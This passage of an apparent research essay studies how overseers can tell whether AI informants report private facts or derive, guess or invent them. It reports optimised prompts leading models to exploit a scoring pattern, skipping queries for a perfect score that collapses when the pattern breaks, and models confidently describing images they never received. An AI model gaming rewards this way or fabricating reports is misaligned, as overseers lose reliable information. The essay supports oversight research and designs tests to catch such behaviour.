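The score gives 0.35 for a correct local answer and 0.15 for the right final choice, and subtracts 0.10 for a query, each averaged over the agents. It adds 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. Two agents that query, warn each other and choose correctly therefore score 0.55, while two that take the local reward and then pick unsafe options score 0.35.

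Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every episode, Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2% and Fable 5 in none. The best open-weight model succeeded in 27.3%. Models often failed even when they asked. OLMo-7B queried 77% of the time, but only 11% of the opportunities to help the other agent ended with a correct warning and a correct choice.

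A second experiment measured how models respond to the price of asking. Malenfant scripted the partner's moves and varied the query cost k and the agent's share α of the team reward. With these weights, a query earns the agent α and costs it k plus the 0.35 local reward, so asking pays only if

α > 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, the agent needs more than 45% of the team reward to gain from querying. Across nine query costs, the share at which Sol began to query more than half the time differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Opus. Sol never queried just below the predicted share and always queried just above it.

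Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so reduced its reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Yet in the full game, Fable queried only 26.7% of the time. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that queries at a loss in one context will do so in another.

### A shortcut with a perfect score

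Malenfant then tried to improve play with GEPA, in which a model reads scored records of its own attempts and rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In three separate runs, it arrived at the same rule of treating the option with the highest utility as unsafe and choosing the next one.

The rule worked because the highest-utility option in the game was always the unsafe one. Nobody told the models this, but they could infer it from their scores. An agent that uses the rule can also collect the local reward, so the scoring favoured the shortcut: two such agents score 1.00 instead of 0.55. Once a model knew the pattern, the hazard was no longer private information, because the model could infer it from the visible text.

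To find out what each set of instructions depended on, Malenfant held the instructions fixed and changed the link between utility and hazard. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when the hazard was unrelated to utility. It fell to zero when the lowest-utility option was always the unsafe one, because Muse kept choosing the second-best option even though the best was safe. The changes had not made the game harder, since Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time under them with its original instructions.

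Opus also reached 100% success with each of three optimised sets of instructions. With one set, it queried every time, and its success stayed at 100% after both changes. With the other two, it almost never queried, and its success fell to 12.5% and then to zero, as Muse's had.

An overseer that only wants right answers may accept a shortcut while the pattern lasts, since it avoids the need to ask. But the overseer can't rely on an informant that uses the shortcut to find the fact once the pattern breaks. Malenfant built the pattern into the game deliberately, so the experiment shows that optimisation can find a shortcut but provides little evidence of how common shortcuts are. The results of Asadi and colleagues suggest they are common in real benchmarks.

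### CREDIT

Malenfant proposes a remedy called CREDIT, which searches for instructions that make a query worth its cost.

1. It takes the visible part of a game and creates matched cases that look identical but hide different hazards. In each agent's case, either of the two highest-utility options can be unsafe, so two agents give four matched cases. No rule based on visible text can solve them all.
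2. In each matched case, it plays the game with an agent's query, then replays it with each valid local answer in place of the query. It regenerates only the later moves that the change affects.
3. It subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it.
4. It credits the query with the smallest of these gains across the matched cases. If the smallest gain is negative, or the agent failed to query in any of the cases, the credit is zero.

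GEPA still writes the candidate instructions. CREDIT first improves the querying, warning and choosing instructions one at a time, then tests them together.

The table gives each model's results under three sets of instructions. Each group of three figures covers instructions with the original link between utility and hazard, with no link, and with the link reversed.

| Model | Query rate | Team success | Queries that beat the best play without them |
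|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 41%, 33%, 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 25%, 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 29%, 53%, 66% | 50%, 23%, 13% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 42%, 54%, 52% | 56%, 26%, 10% |
| Gemma 4B | 92% | 26%, 41%, 48% | 39%, 26%, 20% |

Muse no longer depended on the pattern. The small models mostly asked, but often failed to use the answers.

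The last column shows the main weakness. Under the reversed link, the option that looks best is always safe, so two agents could take the local reward, choose that option and score 1.00. Opus still queried, because CREDIT had taught it to gather facts even when nobody needed them, and it scored 0.55.

Crediting a query with its smallest gain can also leave a useful query with no credit. Suppose both agents query and score 0.55. If one takes the local reward instead, its partner has to guess. A wrong guess lowers the score to 0.20 and a correct one raises it to 0.775, so the query gains 0.35 in one matched case and loses 0.225 in the other. Its credit is zero, although its average gain is 0.0625 if the two cases are equally likely. This happened in all validation games for Opus and most for Muse. Neither model's instructions changed in the final stage, the only one that ranks instructions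 by this credit, so their querying came from the earlier stages. An overseer that pays for individual queries should probably use the average gain.

Other games gave mixed results. In a game about sharing a common resource, CREDIT raised OLMo-7B's rate of efficient use from 1.8% to 29.4%, but its team success fell from 99.7% to 58.6%. CREDIT also needs a simulator that can set the hidden fact and replay every choice.

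### Removing the private source

An overseer can use the same ideas to test any scheme by changing one thing and seeing how the informant's payment changes. The simplest change is to remove the private source. If the payment drops, the source was supplying facts. If it barely moves, the informant was deriving its answers, guessing them or making them up.

The overseer should remove the source without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate in most categories than when they left the image out silently. Announcing the removal would therefore make the source look more important than it is. Silent removal also shows when a model makes things up. Leading models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time, and a judge might have paid for those descriptions.

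For a training scheme, the overseer should also train a copy that never has the source. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with every image replaced by a blank grey one. When they tested it with real images, it showed 78% of the improvement that training on real images gave. In a smaller model, nearly all the improvement disappeared when they removed the images at test time. That test alone would have suggested that the model had learned from the images, though much of the improvement didn't require real images during training. An untrained copy may also miss shortcuts that training would find. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), training a text-only model on the questions raised its scores on two visual benchmarks by 17.9 and 13.1 points.

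Payments with and without the source should be compared on all the questions. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong without the source biases the comparison. Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks this way and had to discard about three quarters of the questions. On what remained of a five-option microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because the filter had removed all its lucky guesses.

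The test requires one more run per question, or one more training run. These extra runs can be too expensive. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) skipped them for commercial models, partly for budget reasons. If an outside company controls the source, the overseer needs the company's help to remove it.

### Swapping the hidden fact

The overseer can instead change the private fact and leave the visible text the same. An informant that consults its source will change its report and keep earning. One that derives its answer from the text will give the same report and earn less when that report is wrong.

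Ye and colleagues did this with pairs of plots. In one pair, the model must find the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is −1 in the first plot and 6 in the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the plots and always gives its most likely answer gets none. Some other pairs change the plot but not the answer, which catches models that change their answer whenever the plot changes.

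Training on such plots raised a model's accuracy at finding unnamed points from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers added a caption that answered the training question, the improvement shrank by nearly two thirds. This is direct evidence that a model can learn less about using the source when it has an easier way to earn the reward.

The overseer can run this test only if it can vary the fact. For example, it can configure a test machine in two ways, but a hospital can't vary which illness a patient has.

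### Giving the source to the overseer

A third test gives the baseline solver access to the private source. If the informant's payment then falls, the scheme was paying it for access to facts. Whatever the informant still earns is payment for derivation, just as the benefit of a debate to a judge who can see everything comes from the arguments.

An overseer with past records can estimate how much a source could help before paying for access. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the maximum value a new signal could add to the information someone's decisions already reflect. If that value is close to zero, the overseer doesn't need the source.

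The source may be confidential, which is often why the overseer hired an informant. The overseer may still be able to inspect a small sample after it has fixed the payments.

### Doubling the baseline's budget

The easiest test is to give the baseline solver twice as much time, money and computing power. If the informant's payment falls, part of it was for derivations the overseer could almost have done itself. If the payment stays the same, the informant may have supplied facts, or a derivation still far beyond the solver's reach, such as finding the key to an encrypted file. The overseer can run this test on a sample of questions without the informant's cooperation.

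### The four tests on one release

The next table gives illustrative average payments, in bits, for the release example under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 1. The overseer has too little time to read its logs, so it opens the market at 50%. All three informants have analysed the logs. The second also runs the private test. The third skips the test because it has noticed a pattern in the release notes that has always matched the test's result.

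| Condition | Logs only | Logs and private test | Logs and pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0.119 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Private source removed | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.394 |
| Hidden fact swapped | 0.119 | 0.394 | −0.192 |
| Source given to the overseer | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Baseline budget doubled | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

For the swap, the overseer sets up the test machines itself so that results are still bad two times in three but no longer follow the pattern. In the fourth row, the overseer knows the test result but hasn't read the logs, so it opens at 79% after a bad result and 16% after a good one. The informants can then add only the log analysis, which is worth less than before because the test result already answers part of the question. Doubling the budget lets the overseer read the logs and open at 70%.

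The last two rows measure whether a report was new to the overseer. They don't distinguish the second informant from the third, because a correct guess about the test result is as new to the overseer as the result itself. Only removing the source or swapping the fact shows how the informant arrived at its report.

The overseer also needs enough cases to detect the drop. About 35 releases, the number calculated earlier, are enough if it can run an AI informant on the same releases with and without the source. If it used separate releases for each condition, it would need about 56 in each.

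### When nobody recorded the private fact

When the private fact exists only in the informant's memory, such as a doctor's impression from talking to a patient, the overseer has nothing to remove, change or give to its solver. The overseer can still double the baseline's budget, but that doesn't show where the informant's advantage came from.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test for this situation. They pair cases whose public inputs match and swap the expert's forecasts within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert used only the public inputs, the swapped forecasts should do as well as the originals. If swapping usually makes the forecasts worse, the expert used other information. Even a very long derivation from the public inputs can't produce this result, because it would apply equally to both cases in a pair.

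Suppose an overseer pairs releases with identical public inputs, and the informant reports 90% or 30% depending on its private test. Only pairs whose reports and outcomes both differ are informative, and about 29% of pairs meet that condition. If the reports score better than they would if swapped in all of five such pairs, chance alone would produce that result one time in 32. Collecting five informative pairs takes about 17 pairs.

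Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They matched patients on the nine inputs to a standard risk score. The doctors' decisions reflected information that the score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate. An informant can therefore have valuable private facts and still do worse than the baseline if it uses the public inputs badly.

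Cases described by nine numbers are easy to match, but no two releases have the same logs. If the overseer pairs releases that are merely similar, an informant may pass by noticing a difference in the logs that the matching ignored. If it pairs releases with the same baseline forecast, the test shows only that the informant improves on the baseline, which a derivation from the logs could also do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers' actions, but because an action can itself change a student's outcome, it is harder to tell what the adviser knew.

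All of these versions need outcomes. If the overseer has neither outcomes nor a record of the private fact, it can't test whether past payments were for private information. For future payments, it can require informants to save the raw output of each private test before they report.
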